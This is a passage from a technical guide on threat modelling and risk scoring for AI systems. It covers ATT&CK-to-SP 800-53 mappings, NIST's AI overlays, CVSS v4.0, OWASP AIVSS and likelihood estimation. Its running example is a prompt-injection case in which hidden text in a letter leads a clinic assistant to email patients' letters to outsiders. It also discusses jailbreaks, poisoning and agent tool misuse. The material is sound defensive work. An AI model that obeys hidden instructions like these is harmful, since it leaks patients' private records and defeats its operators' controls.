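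A link means only that the control may prevent the technique from succeeding. The team still has to decide which of the six controls to install first, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense leaves organisations to work out how the controls apply in their own environment.

A missing link between a technique and a control is also ambiguous, because either may be outside the crosswalk's scope. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense excludes some control families and enhancements, controls that consist of written policy, and techniques that attackers use before they get in, such as researching a victim.

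Radaideh and Khreis (2026), in *SMSI*, count 470 techniques in the crosswalk. ATT&CK now has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so at least a third would have no entry in the edition they used. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mappings Explorer* includes editions for ATT&CK versions 8.2 to 14.1, all older than version 19, so a team that needs controls for T1685 will have to search for the old T1562 instead.

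*Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes the Mappings Editor, MITRE's tool for updating such mappings. The editor flags each link whose ATT&CK entry has changed and shows whether the change affects the identifier, name, description or mitigations. A changed mitigation deserves the closest look, because the analysts based the link on it.

The crosswalk's links are also concentrated in a few control families. In the edition for ATT&CK 14.1, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists 4,995 links across ten families. Access Control, Configuration Management, and System and Information Integrity account for 3,533 of these, or 71%. The nine Configuration Management controls average 124 links each. Very different techniques therefore have similar lists of controls.

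Only the first step of the attack on the assistant, logging in to a clinic's email with a stolen password, has an ATT&CK identifier (T1078.004). The crosswalk lists many controls for the parent technique, but the fracture company can't install most of them because the mailbox belongs to the clinic. The company can require multi-factor login in its contract with the clinic. On its own, it can also stop treating a letter as safe just because it comes from a familiar address. Each chosen control should therefore be listed with the organisation that will carry it out.

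### How well software reproduces the links

Radaideh and Khreis tried to automate every step from a system diagram to a ranked list of controls. Their program, SMSI, a course project at the University of Ottawa, reads a formal model of the system, finds known vulnerabilities in each software component, predicts which ATT&CK techniques those vulnerabilities allow, and recommends SP 800-53 controls. It shows the component, vulnerability and technique behind each recommendation so an analyst can check the reasoning.

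The SMSI demonstration used an invented hospital gateway that connects medical devices to a cloud service. The gateway had nine software components with 199 known vulnerabilities. One component used a version of Log4j, a logging library, that contains the Log4Shell flaw. SMSI linked this flaw to techniques such as T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application), and then to controls including AC-3, SC-7 (boundary protection), SI-3 and SI-10.

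If the crosswalk covers a technique, SMSI looks up its controls there. It also compares the wording of techniques and controls, and combines the two results:

score = 0.72 × crosswalk link (1 or 0) + 0.28 × text similarity

A control without a link can score at most 0.28, so it cannot outrank a linked control for the same technique. SMSI then multiplies the score by the highest severity rating among the relevant vulnerabilities.

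Radaideh and Khreis tested whether software could predict the links without looking them up. They set aside 94 techniques, a fifth of the crosswalk, and gave each technique's description to six text-matching models, which ranked the SP 800-53 controls by how well they fit the description. A suggested control counted as correct if the crosswalk linked it to that technique.

| Model | First suggestion correct | At least one correct in the first ten | Mean reciprocal rank |
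|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBERT, as published | 44.7% | 79.8% | 0.582 |
| SecureBERT, further trained on the crosswalk | 12.8% | 50.0% | 0.239 |
| ATTACK-BERT, further trained on the crosswalk | 8.5% | 43.6% | 0.195 |
| TF-IDF, which compares word frequencies | 3.2% | 40.4% | 0.179 |
| MiniLM, a small general-purpose model | 4.3% | 27.7% | 0.124 |
| ATTACK-BERT, as published | 4.3% | 26.6% | 0.113 |

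Mean reciprocal rank is higher when a model ranks a correct control near the top. If the first correct control is in position 1 for one technique, 2 for another and 4 for a third, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58, which is close to the best model's score.

SecureBERT, a language model trained on security texts, was clearly the best of the six. Radaideh and Khreis suggest it did well because ATT&CK and SP 800-53 both use formal security language. Further training made it worse, which they attribute to the small amount of training data.

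Because AC-6 has so many links, a program that always answered "AC-6" would be right for about 200 of the 470 techniques, or 43%. This suggests that the best model, at 44.7%, was barely better than a fixed guess on its first suggestion and that the other five were much worse. The comparison is rough because the two counts may come from different editions of the crosswalk. Radaideh and Khreis do not report a baseline of this kind.

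The test also uses the crosswalk as its answer key, so a high score would show that a model can choose the same controls as the center's analysts, but not that those controls stop attacks.

The earlier stage of the program matters more, because even a perfect lookup returns the wrong controls if the technique is wrong. Gemma-4 26B, a general language model, performed best at that stage. Its first suggestion was correct for 51.8% of 419 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Its first five suggestions included only 35.4% of all the correct techniques, since a vulnerability often has several.

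SMSI would also miss most of the fracture company's problems, because it starts from published vulnerabilities. For example, the search account can read every clinic's letters because of a mistake in the company's own settings, which no public database would list. Radaideh and Khreis say analysts must review SMSI's output, and they leave it to future work to test whether the tool saves analysts effort. For now, SMSI is most useful for the conventional software around a model, where published vulnerabilities are common.

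### NIST's overlays for AI systems

An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 controls to a particular kind of system, so that each organisation doesn't have to do so itself. NIST began its AI overlays under the name COSAiS. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep the old wording, so a search should include both names.

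The project has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

The fracture company would probably need four of the overlays. Its image model is predictive, its assistant is both generative and an agent, and the company is also a developer because it trained the image model. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in this way.

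The most detailed document so far is an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. NIST starts from the attacks in its taxonomy, AI 100-2, and maps them to SP 800-53 controls. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have and tailors the selection to two example companies, one that predicts when machines will need repair and one that screens job applicants.

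The outline assumes that the organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline. This keeps the overlay short, but a small company that has never used SP 800-53 could mistake the overlay for a complete list of controls. NIST asked reviewers whether the assumption is sensible.

The outline works through 11 controls and names 48 more as candidates. The three below show how NIST adapts them.

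| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the outline adds | Attacks it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Yes | Give training pipelines, model services and monitoring agents their own identities, and limit each to specific data, model files and computing resources. | Poisoning |
| RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. | Poisoning |
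| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Prevent people from extracting the model's workings or training data through ordinary use of the application. | Model extraction and privacy attacks |

The guidance on AC-6 is the most useful of the three because a developer can act on it immediately. If the fracture company's training program and its public service use separate accounts instead of sharing one, an intruder who takes over the service cannot also change the training data.

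Security teams usually use SC-7(10) to stop files from leaving a network. The overlay outline also applies it to the rival who copies the fracture model through queries, even though every answer leaves the network legitimately. NIST says extra protections are necessary but does not specify them, so the company would have to choose its own, such as a limit on the number of X-rays each customer can submit.

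The link between RA-5 and poisoning is weaker. A scanner can find an outdated machine-learning library that an attacker could exploit, but it won't detect mislabelled training images.

NIST adds an explanation to each of the 11 controls and, for RA-5, recommends when to scan, but it leaves the requirements unchanged. Seven of the 11 are control enhancements, which the crosswalk excludes, so a team that has used only the crosswalk will find new material even in this short sample.

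The overlays are behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. The project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists only the concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, a team can borrow ideas from the outline but should not claim to comply with a NIST overlay for AI.

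### Signs of a poor selection

A list of controls can look thorough and still protect very little, and one sign of this is that nobody has written down how to test them. MITRE (2022) describes the effects in another of its mappings, from resilience controls to ATT&CK, as "testable hypotheses" for penetration or adversarial testing. Any control in a threat table is likewise a prediction that an attack will fail, so the team should test it by trying the attack.

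SAFE-AI's interview questions do not fill this gap by themselves. Many have model answers with blanks to fill in, such as a statement that the platform uses certain checks to prevent indirect prompt injection. The person responsible can enter a product's name without knowing whether the product works. For the assistant, a better record would include the following.

| Control | What it means in this system | Test |
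|---|---|---|
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | A filter removes text that a human reader could not see. | Send letters with hidden text, both typed and scanned, and count how often the assistant obeys. |
| AC-6, Least Privilege | The search account can open letters only from the clinic that is asking. | Log in as one clinic and ask for another clinic's dummy letter. |
| AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | The email function accepts only listed addresses. | Tell the assistant to send a dummy letter to an outside address. |
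| AU-2, Event Logging | The system records every attempt to send email. | Look for the blocked email in the log. |

The tests for AC-6 and AC-4 have clear results because conventional software either allows or blocks the action. The SI-10 test needs many trials because a language model may follow the instructions in a letter once and ignore them the next time. Ten trials without a failure are weak evidence, since an assistant that follows the instructions in a quarter of such letters would still pass all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

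Giving every threat the same controls is also a bad sign. This happens easily when a team copies from the crosswalk, because three control families supply most of its links. Some repetition is reasonable, and AC-6 appears in ten of SAFE-AI's 40 rows. But a repeated control should mean something different in each row. For AC-6, that could be narrower permissions for a search account in one row and fewer people with access to the training labels in another. If the team can't say what a control means for a particular threat, it should remove it from that row.

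A team can check its choices by hiding the threat column and asking a colleague to work out which threat each list of controls addresses. If the lists are interchangeable, the team has probably copied its baseline into every row. It can move the controls that apply to every threat into one shared list and keep in each row only those it chose for that threat.

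## Scoring severity

Each row of the fracture company's table has an attack technique, a weakness and a set of controls, but the table doesn't show which row to deal with first. That depends partly on severity, or how bad the consequences would be if someone exploited the weakness. None of the three catalogues rates the severity of individual threats. ATT&CK has no severity scores. The low, moderate and high baselines in SP 800-53 apply to whole systems, so every flaw in the assistant would get the same rating. OWASP ranks whole categories of weakness.

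Security teams usually take severity scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a 0-to-10 scale maintained by the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes CVSS scores for almost all known vulnerabilities, so a team can look up flaws in the products it uses. The fracture company will have to do its own scoring for mistakes in its settings, such as the excessive permissions on the assistant's search account.

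### How CVSS v4.0 works

Version 4.0 has 11 base metrics. An assessor picks a value for each from a short list, and a calculator turns the choices into a score. Five metrics describe how hard the flaw is to exploit, and six describe the damage. The last column of the table shows the scoring for the hidden text that makes the assistant email patients' letters to a stranger.

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values | Hidden text in a letter |
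|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where the attacker must be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network: letters arrive by email |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker must get past a defence against this kind of attack | Low, High | Low: there is no filter yet |
| Attack Requirements | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | None, Present | None, though this is debatable |
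| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High | None, if the assistant reads letters from anyone |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must do something | None, Passive, Active | None: the assistant reads letters automatically |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (three metrics) | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | None, Low, High | High for confidentiality, None for the others |
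| Impact on subsequent systems (three metrics) | The same three losses elsewhere | None, Low, High | None |

These choices give the hidden-text flaw a score of 8.7, which CVSS rates as High (7.0 to 8.9). The other bands are Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

The vulnerable system is the one that contains the flaw, and subsequent systems are anything else that is harmed. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists this split among the main changes from version 3, which had a single "Scope" metric instead. The split suits AI systems fairly well, because a fooled model often causes harm elsewhere. The specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, includes human safety among the things a flaw can affect. If an altered X-ray makes the fracture model miss a break, the harm to the patient counts as an effect on human safety.

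The assessor still has to decide where one system ends and the next begins. In the table, the assistant and its store of letters are a single system. Drawing the boundary around the language model alone would make the leak an impact on a subsequent system and lower the score for the same theft. The team should record the boundary it chose and use it in every row.

A base score also doesn't account for the organisation's circumstances. The search account's flaw would have the same base score if the store held only dummy letters. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the base score measures severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. Two further groups of metrics adjust the score. Threat metrics cover whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics cover what the system is worth to its owner and how well the owner protects it. A label shows which groups the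 assessor used, from "CVSS-B" for the base score alone to "CVSS-BTE" for all three. The NVD can't supply the environmental metrics because they depend on each organisation's systems. According to the security company Rapid7 (2023), many organisations skip the optional metrics because they take time and staff.

### A flaw that works only some of the time

CVSS works best for software that always responds the same way to the same input. The assistant obeyed the hidden text in 4 of 10 trials, and CVSS has no metric for success rate.

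Attack Requirements is the nearest fit for a model's randomness. Its value is Present when, for instance, the attacker has to win a race between two programs and may need several tries. Randomness looks similar, but an assessor could also choose None, because the attacker only has to send more letters. The choice makes little difference for this flaw, which scores 8.7 with None and 8.2 with Present, both rated High.

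More importantly, the same value covers every success rate. If each letter has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who sends five has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵). If each has a 1% chance, five letters give about a 5% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 300 letters, which somebody would probably notice. CVSS would score the two flaws identically. The team should therefore record the success rate, the number of trials and whether an attacker could keep trying unnoticed, and use them later to estimate likelihood.

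The damage can also vary from one attempt to the next. One may leak a letter, while another produces only a clumsy draft. The team should score the worst outcome it can reasonably expect, since an attacker who can retry will eventually achieve it.

CVSS is a worse fit for failures without an attacker. When the assistant names the wrong wrist in a report, there is no attack vector or required privilege to record. The team can describe the consequence in plain words, such as a doctor treating the wrong arm, and rate it on a simple scale of its own. It shouldn't invent CVSS values to fill the column.

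For attacks that nobody has scored before, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) adapts the exploitability values of a similar CVE, an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities, and records the reasons. The CVE must have a similar point of attack and similar preconditions. The weakness of this approach is that an exploit of the known flaw may work every time, while the attack on the model does not.

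The same paper has a useful way to score attacks with several steps. It arranges the steps in a tree, gives each step only exploitability values, and adds the impact once, at the attacker's final goal. The fracture company has separate rows for following the hidden text, searching the letters and emailing them out. If it gave each row the full impact of the leak, it would count one theft as three serious problems.

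### Whether the scores tell attacks apart

A severity score is useful only if it differs between attacks that deserve different responses. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, ran an early test of this on language models. They collected 56 published attacks, eight for each of seven types, and scored them with four systems:

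- CVSS, using the older version 3 metrics.
- DREAD, which averages ratings out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology, which combines ratings for likelihood and impact.
- SSVC, a decision tree that leads to a priority such as "Immediate" instead of a number.

Three language models, including GPT-4o, did the scoring. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the answers and checked the reasoning. They found little variation and concluded that the existing systems are poorly suited to attacks on language models. However, their CVSS scores for three of the types are more mixed.

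| Type of attack | CVSS scores for the eight attacks |
|---|---|
| Extraction of data or prompts | 6.8 (five attacks), 8.6 (three) |
| Inferring what was in the training data | 6.8 (two), 8.6 (six) |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 5.3, 5.9 (two), 7.5 (three), 8.5, 9.3 |

The 16 extraction and inference attacks receive only two different scores, and their metrics differ only in Attack Complexity. CVSS separates the poisoning attacks much better, with ratings from Medium to Critical, because they differ in the access the attacker needs.

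The study is better evidence that CVSS is coarse than that it is wrong, because low variation in scores isn't necessarily a fault. Eight ways of extracting training data might be about equally severe, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan had no independent measure of harm to compare with the scores. They also averaged three sets of ratings, which reduces variation by pulling extreme values towards the middle.

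The paper also accidentally tests the consistency of its scoring, because one attack, which extracts personal details from language models, appears under both extraction and inference and so has two sets of scores. CVSS gave 8.6 both times and DREAD gave 8.0 both times, but the OWASP method gave 3.7 ("High") the first time and 4.0 ("Critical") the second. Elsewhere in the results, a score of 3.7 is labelled "Critical". There is also an arithmetic error in the DREAD score for one inference attack, whose ratings of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 5 average 7.0 (High) but whose listed score is 6.4 (Medium). A team that copies published scores should recalculate them first.

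Later studies found similar problems. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored a set of threats with both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP method. Where the two severities differed, the OWASP one was usually higher, and six threats were Critical under OWASP but none under CVSS. Most jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions, received the same impact ratings of high for integrity and low for confidentiality and availability. A team should never mix scores from two systems in one column, since a threat could move up the list merely because someone scored it with the OWASP method.

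*SkillVetBench* (2026) scored skills for AI agents with CVSS v4.0, and here the averages did differ by category. Memory poisoning averaged 4.54, prompt injection 3.57, supply chain problems 2.30 and data exposure 1.84, while harmless skills scored 0. *SkillVetBench* argues that CVSS scores data exposure and supply chain problems too low, citing a language model judge that labelled those skills suspicious. It attributes the danger to instructions that make an agent leak data while it runs, which a fixed score doesn't capture.

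This is plausible, and it should worry a company whose main fear is the exposure of patients' letters. But a disagreement between two scoring methods doesn't show which is right, and *SkillVetBench* proposes one of them, the judge. Measuring how much data each skill leaked in a test would settle the question better.

*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own way of rating AI risk, argues that CVSS cannot adjust scores for features specific to AI. OWASP has built a scoring system to make such adjustments for AI agents.

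### OWASP's score for agents

The OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS v4.0 base score and raises it according to what the AI agent can do. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 was due in 2026, but 0.8 still appears to be the latest.

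AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in a more capable system. OWASP gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. This is serious in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The assessor rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column of the table shows the ratings from OWASP's worked example of tool misuse. In that example, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent on the public internet, and the agent uses its code-writing tools to infect the company's internal systems.

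| Factor | Rated 0 if | Rated 1 if | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems | 1.0 |
| Tools | It has no tools, or can only read | It has broad, powerful tools | 1.0 |
| Language | It accepts only structured input | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1.0 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Many outside signals drive its decisions | 1.0 |
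| Non-determinism | The same input always has the same result | Results vary widely and guardrails are weak | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Logs fully explain each action | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1.0 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles or cross between customers | 1.0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 1.0 |
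| Self-modification | Its setup is fixed | It can change its tools or write and run code | 0.5 |

The ratings add up to 9.0. The assessor then chooses a threat multiplier, which is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97. OWASP sets it close to 1.00 because attacks on agents are often just text, so little work separates a demonstration from an attack. The final choice is a mitigation factor of 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. The formulas are:

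uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The tool-misuse flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4 and no mitigation, which gives:

uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

score = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 = 9.9

AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, so this score is Critical. CVSS v3.1 scores can't go into the formula because that version records impacts differently. This rules out many older published scores, including those from Mansour Bahar and Wazan.

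### Testing the formula

The formula is easier to judge after some rearranging. If k stands for (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier, then before mitigation:

score = (1 − k) × CVSS + k × 10

The result is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. In the tool-misuse case k is 0.873, so the CVSS score has a weight of about 13%. If every factor and the multiplier are 1, k is also 1 and the CVSS score has no weight. Every flaw in such an agent then scores 10.0 before mitigation, whether it exposes the whole customer database or only a software version number.

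Few agents will have the maximum on every factor, but the effect is still strong well below the maximum. With a factor sum of 8.0 and the default multiplier, the lowest possible score is about 7.8, so every flaw in the agent is rated High or Critical. Scores in OWASP's ten worked cases also cluster at the high end.

| Worked case | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploited | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.5 | 10.0 (Critical) |
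| Tool misuse | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.0 | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.5 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Access control violation | 8.7 (High) | 8.0 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 (High) | 7.5 | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 (High) | 8.0 | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 (Medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (High) |
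| Untraceability | 5.3 (Medium) | 6.5 | 8.3 (High) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (Low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (High) |

CVSS spreads the ten cases over four bands, while AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so a team with these ten flaws would know less about which to fix first than it would with CVSS. AIVSS changes the order only by swapping identity impersonation and cascading failures, both Critical, although OWASP expects it to reorder findings substantially.

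The threat multiplier alone can move a flaw into another severity band. The cascading-failures case, with a CVSS score of 7.1 and a factor sum of 8.0, scores 9.4 (Critical) with the default multiplier of 0.97. If nobody has published an exploit, the multiplier is 0.50 and the score falls to 8.3 (High). The chance of an attack has changed but its consequences have not, so AIVSS partly measures likelihood. A team that estimates likelihood separately should use the same multiplier for every row to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

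Mitigation causes a bigger problem because it can take a score below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the "baseline risk floor". The agent's abilities add to that floor, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score. With strong mitigation, the tool-misuse case, nearly the worst of the ten, falls from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score of 9.4. No flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7 out of 10, however harmful a failure would be, because the factor is 0.67. Goal manipulation, the mildest case, falls from 7.1 to 4.7, which is still more than double its CVSS score of 2.1. Both cases are then rated Medium.

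The same safeguard can also count twice. If the fracture company required a person to approve every outgoing email, the assistant's autonomy rating would fall, and an assessor might also record the approval step as a mitigation. Leaving the mitigation factor at 1.00 and reporting the safeguards' test results in a separate column would be clearer.

OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It calls the 0.67 figure provisional. The project agreed on it by consensus and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. OWASP also says AIVSS scores are not directly comparable to CVSS base scores. It describes AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning they rank flaws but don't measure how far apart they are. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not represent the same extra harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, so OWASP tells users not to average scores across findings.

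That last warning also applies to the formula, which averages ten ordinal ratings. Moving from no memory to session memory adds 0.5, as does moving from read-only tools to limited write access, but there is no evidence that the first adds as much danger as the second. OWASP could test the weights by comparing scores with losses in real incidents, but version 0.8 has no such comparison.

The scoring system's main outside check is a December 2025 survey of contributors, who ranked access control violation as the most severe of the ten risks, followed closely by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. Goal manipulation has the lowest score of the worked cases, at 7.1. This doesn't quite contradict the survey, because the worked case is a mild one in which an assistant without tools gives inaccurate answers. The 7.1 therefore doesn't represent the severity of goal manipulation in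 general. The survey is also weak validation, since the respondents had helped to build the system.

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, the formula supports OWASP's advice to limit the agent before patching the flaw. For goal manipulation, removing the agent's long-term memory would lower the overall score by about 0.8, while a partial fix that cut the CVSS score from 2.1 to 1.1 would lower it by about 0.4. These numbers follow from how OWASP built the formula and aren't evidence about real attacks. But the advice makes sense for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to patch completely. For an ordinary bug with a complete fix, installing the fix makes more sense.

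### Whether two assessors would agree

Rapid7 attributes some of the variation in CVSS scores to assessors' biases and how they interpret the metrics. *From Description to Score* (2025) tests whether language models can assign these metrics from a vulnerability's written description alone, and examines the inconsistencies in their answers. Scoring vulnerabilities this way could help with the NVD's backlog.

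Mansour Bahar and Wazan also checked their three models against nine older vulnerabilities with official scores. The models' combined CVSS values matched the official ones exactly for seven of the nine, but all the SSVC values matched for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe the results as closely aligned and attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. The CVSS result is encouraging, but those scores had been public for years and the models may have memorized some of them, so a new attack on a private assistant would be a harder test.

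AIVSS leaves more room for disagreement than CVSS because its worked cases don't always follow its own definitions. For example, an agent should get a full 1 for self-modification if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code, but in the memory-manipulation case an agent gets a 1 when it only retrieves documents from a poisoned store. By that standard, the fracture company's assistant would also count as self-modifying. In the impersonation case, several ratings describe the attacker's deepfake software rather than an agent the victim runs.

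Sometimes one such choice changes the severity band. In the critical-systems case, a water treatment agent gets a 1 for multi-agent interaction because it controls pumps and other equipment. An assessor who didn't count pumps as agents might give it a 0, and the score would drop from 9.2 (Critical) to 8.9 (High).

Disagreements between assessors matter most for flaws with low CVSS scores, which have the most room for uplift. With the default multiplier, changing one factor from 0 to 1 adds only 0.06 to a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4, but 0.77 to one with a score of 2.1. Two assessors who differ on three factors would be more than two points apart on the second flaw, enough to move it from Medium to High.

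The fracture company can find out how much this affects its own table by extending the two-person test of its threat categories to severity scores. The two colleagues should compare the individual metrics as well as the totals, since different choices can produce the same total. A disagreement might lead to a rule such as "retrieving a document is not self-modification". Each row should keep the full list of metric values, with a reason for any that were hard to choose. A later reviewer can then change one value without guessing how the team arrived at 8.7.

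## Estimating the likelihood of exploitation

The hidden-text flaw in the fracture company's assistant has a severity score of 8.7, but the company can't tell from that score whether to expect a theft this month or once in fifty years. It also needs the likelihood of exploitation, the chance that an attacker tries to exploit a weakness and succeeds within a stated period. Every row of the table should use the same period, and a year is convenient because most companies budget by the year.

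### Whether an attacker tries and whether the attempt works

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) separates the likelihood that an adversary starts an attack from the likelihood that the attack does harm once started. The first depends on the adversary's intent, targets and abilities, and the second depends on the adversary's abilities and how serious the vulnerability is. This split is useful because most controls affect only one likelihood. For example, a filter for hidden text makes an attack less likely to work but does little to stop people from trying.

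Both estimates use the same five levels, which NIST also gives as ranges on a scale from 0 to 100: Very Low (0–4), Low (5–20), Moderate (21–79), High (80–95) and Very High (96–100). The assessor then looks up the overall likelihood in this table.

| Attack starts | Harm: Very High | Harm: High | Harm: Moderate | Harm: Low | Harm: Very Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low |
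| High | Very High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very Low |
| Very Low | Low | Low | Low | Very Low | Very Low |

Suppose the team thinks that someone is somewhat likely to attack the assistant this year (Moderate) and that the attack would almost certainly work (Very High). The table gives an overall likelihood of High. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* points out that this is impossible, because a theft can't be more likely than the attack that causes it. The institute promotes a competing method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), but its objection is sound and applies to seven of the 25 cells. NIST says in a footnote that its likelihoods are scores and not statistical probabilities, but this is a weak defence because all the scores use the same five words.

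To fix this, the institute multiplies the low ends of the two ranges, multiplies the high ends, and takes the midpoint of the two products. For Moderate and Very High, the products are about 20% (0.21 × 0.96) and 79% (0.79 × 1.00). The midpoint is about 50%, so the overall likelihood is Moderate.

In seven other cells, the overall likelihood is higher than the likelihood that an attack does harm. This can be correct if the attacker tries many times, although it looks like the same mistake.

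For failures without an attacker, NIST has a separate scale based on frequency. An error that happens one to ten times a year is Moderate, and one that happens more than 100 times a year is Very High. The team could rate wrong-wrist reports on this scale by having a radiologist check a sample.

### OWASP's likelihood and impact factors

OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology replaces the two broad judgements with a list of smaller ones. It has eight likelihood factors, four about the attackers and four about the vulnerability, each with a few fixed options rated from 0 to 9. Eight more factors cover impact, of which four are technical (confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability) and four concern the business. OWASP advises using the business factors where the team has good information about them.

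| Factor | Option chosen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | Advanced computer user | 5 |
| Motive | Possible reward | 4 |
| Opportunity | No access or resources required | 9 |
| Size of group | Anonymous internet users | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | Easy | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | Easy | 5 |
| Awareness | Obvious | 6 |
| Intrusion detection | Logged without review | 8 |
| Financial damage | Significant effect on annual profit | 7 |
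| Reputation damage | Loss of major accounts | 4 |
| Non-compliance | Clear violation | 5 |
| Privacy violation | Thousands of people | 7 |

Likelihood is the average of the first eight ratings, 53/8 or about 6.6. Business impact is the average of the last four, 23/4 or about 5.8. Scores below 3 are low, scores from 3 to just under 6 are medium, and scores of 6 or more are high. High likelihood and medium impact give an overall severity of High.

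Small rating choices can change the result. If the assessor called the leak a "high profile violation" (7) instead of a "clear violation" (5), impact would rise to 6.25 and the overall severity to Critical. Averaging also hides factors that should be decisive. If attackers had almost nothing to gain, the motive rating would fall to 1, but likelihood would still be 6.25, or High, even though hardly anyone would attempt the attack.

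OWASP opens its page with a disclaimer about the long-running debate over the skill factor and refers readers to more mature methods, including SP 800-30. It also suggests adjusting the ratings until they match those of a team of experts. The method is a reasonable checklist for a discussion, but a likelihood score of 6.6 is not a probability and is not tied to a time period.

### Evidence on ordinary software flaws

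For a known flaw in a published product, the team can use data about real attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes alongside CVSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) describes the scores as dynamic, so a score copied into a table soon goes out of date. A score of 10% is the probability of an attack anywhere in the world, not of an attack on the fracture company.

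Analysts test a forecast like this by waiting 30 days and comparing the scores with the attacks that sensors recorded. For example, a team might patch the 300 highest-scoring flaws out of 10,000. If attackers exploit 100 of the 10,000 in the next month, and 70 of those are among the 300, the team's coverage is 70% (70/100) and its efficiency is 23% (70/300). The probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws that score 10%. These tests don't count attacks that the sensors missed.

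The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021 to list flaws that attackers have already used. An entry is strong evidence of real attacks, but the catalogue is incomplete, so a flaw's absence is only weak evidence of safety. VulnCheck, a security company with its own larger list, runs vulnerable computers on the internet to see who attacks them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws in these computers, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalogue.

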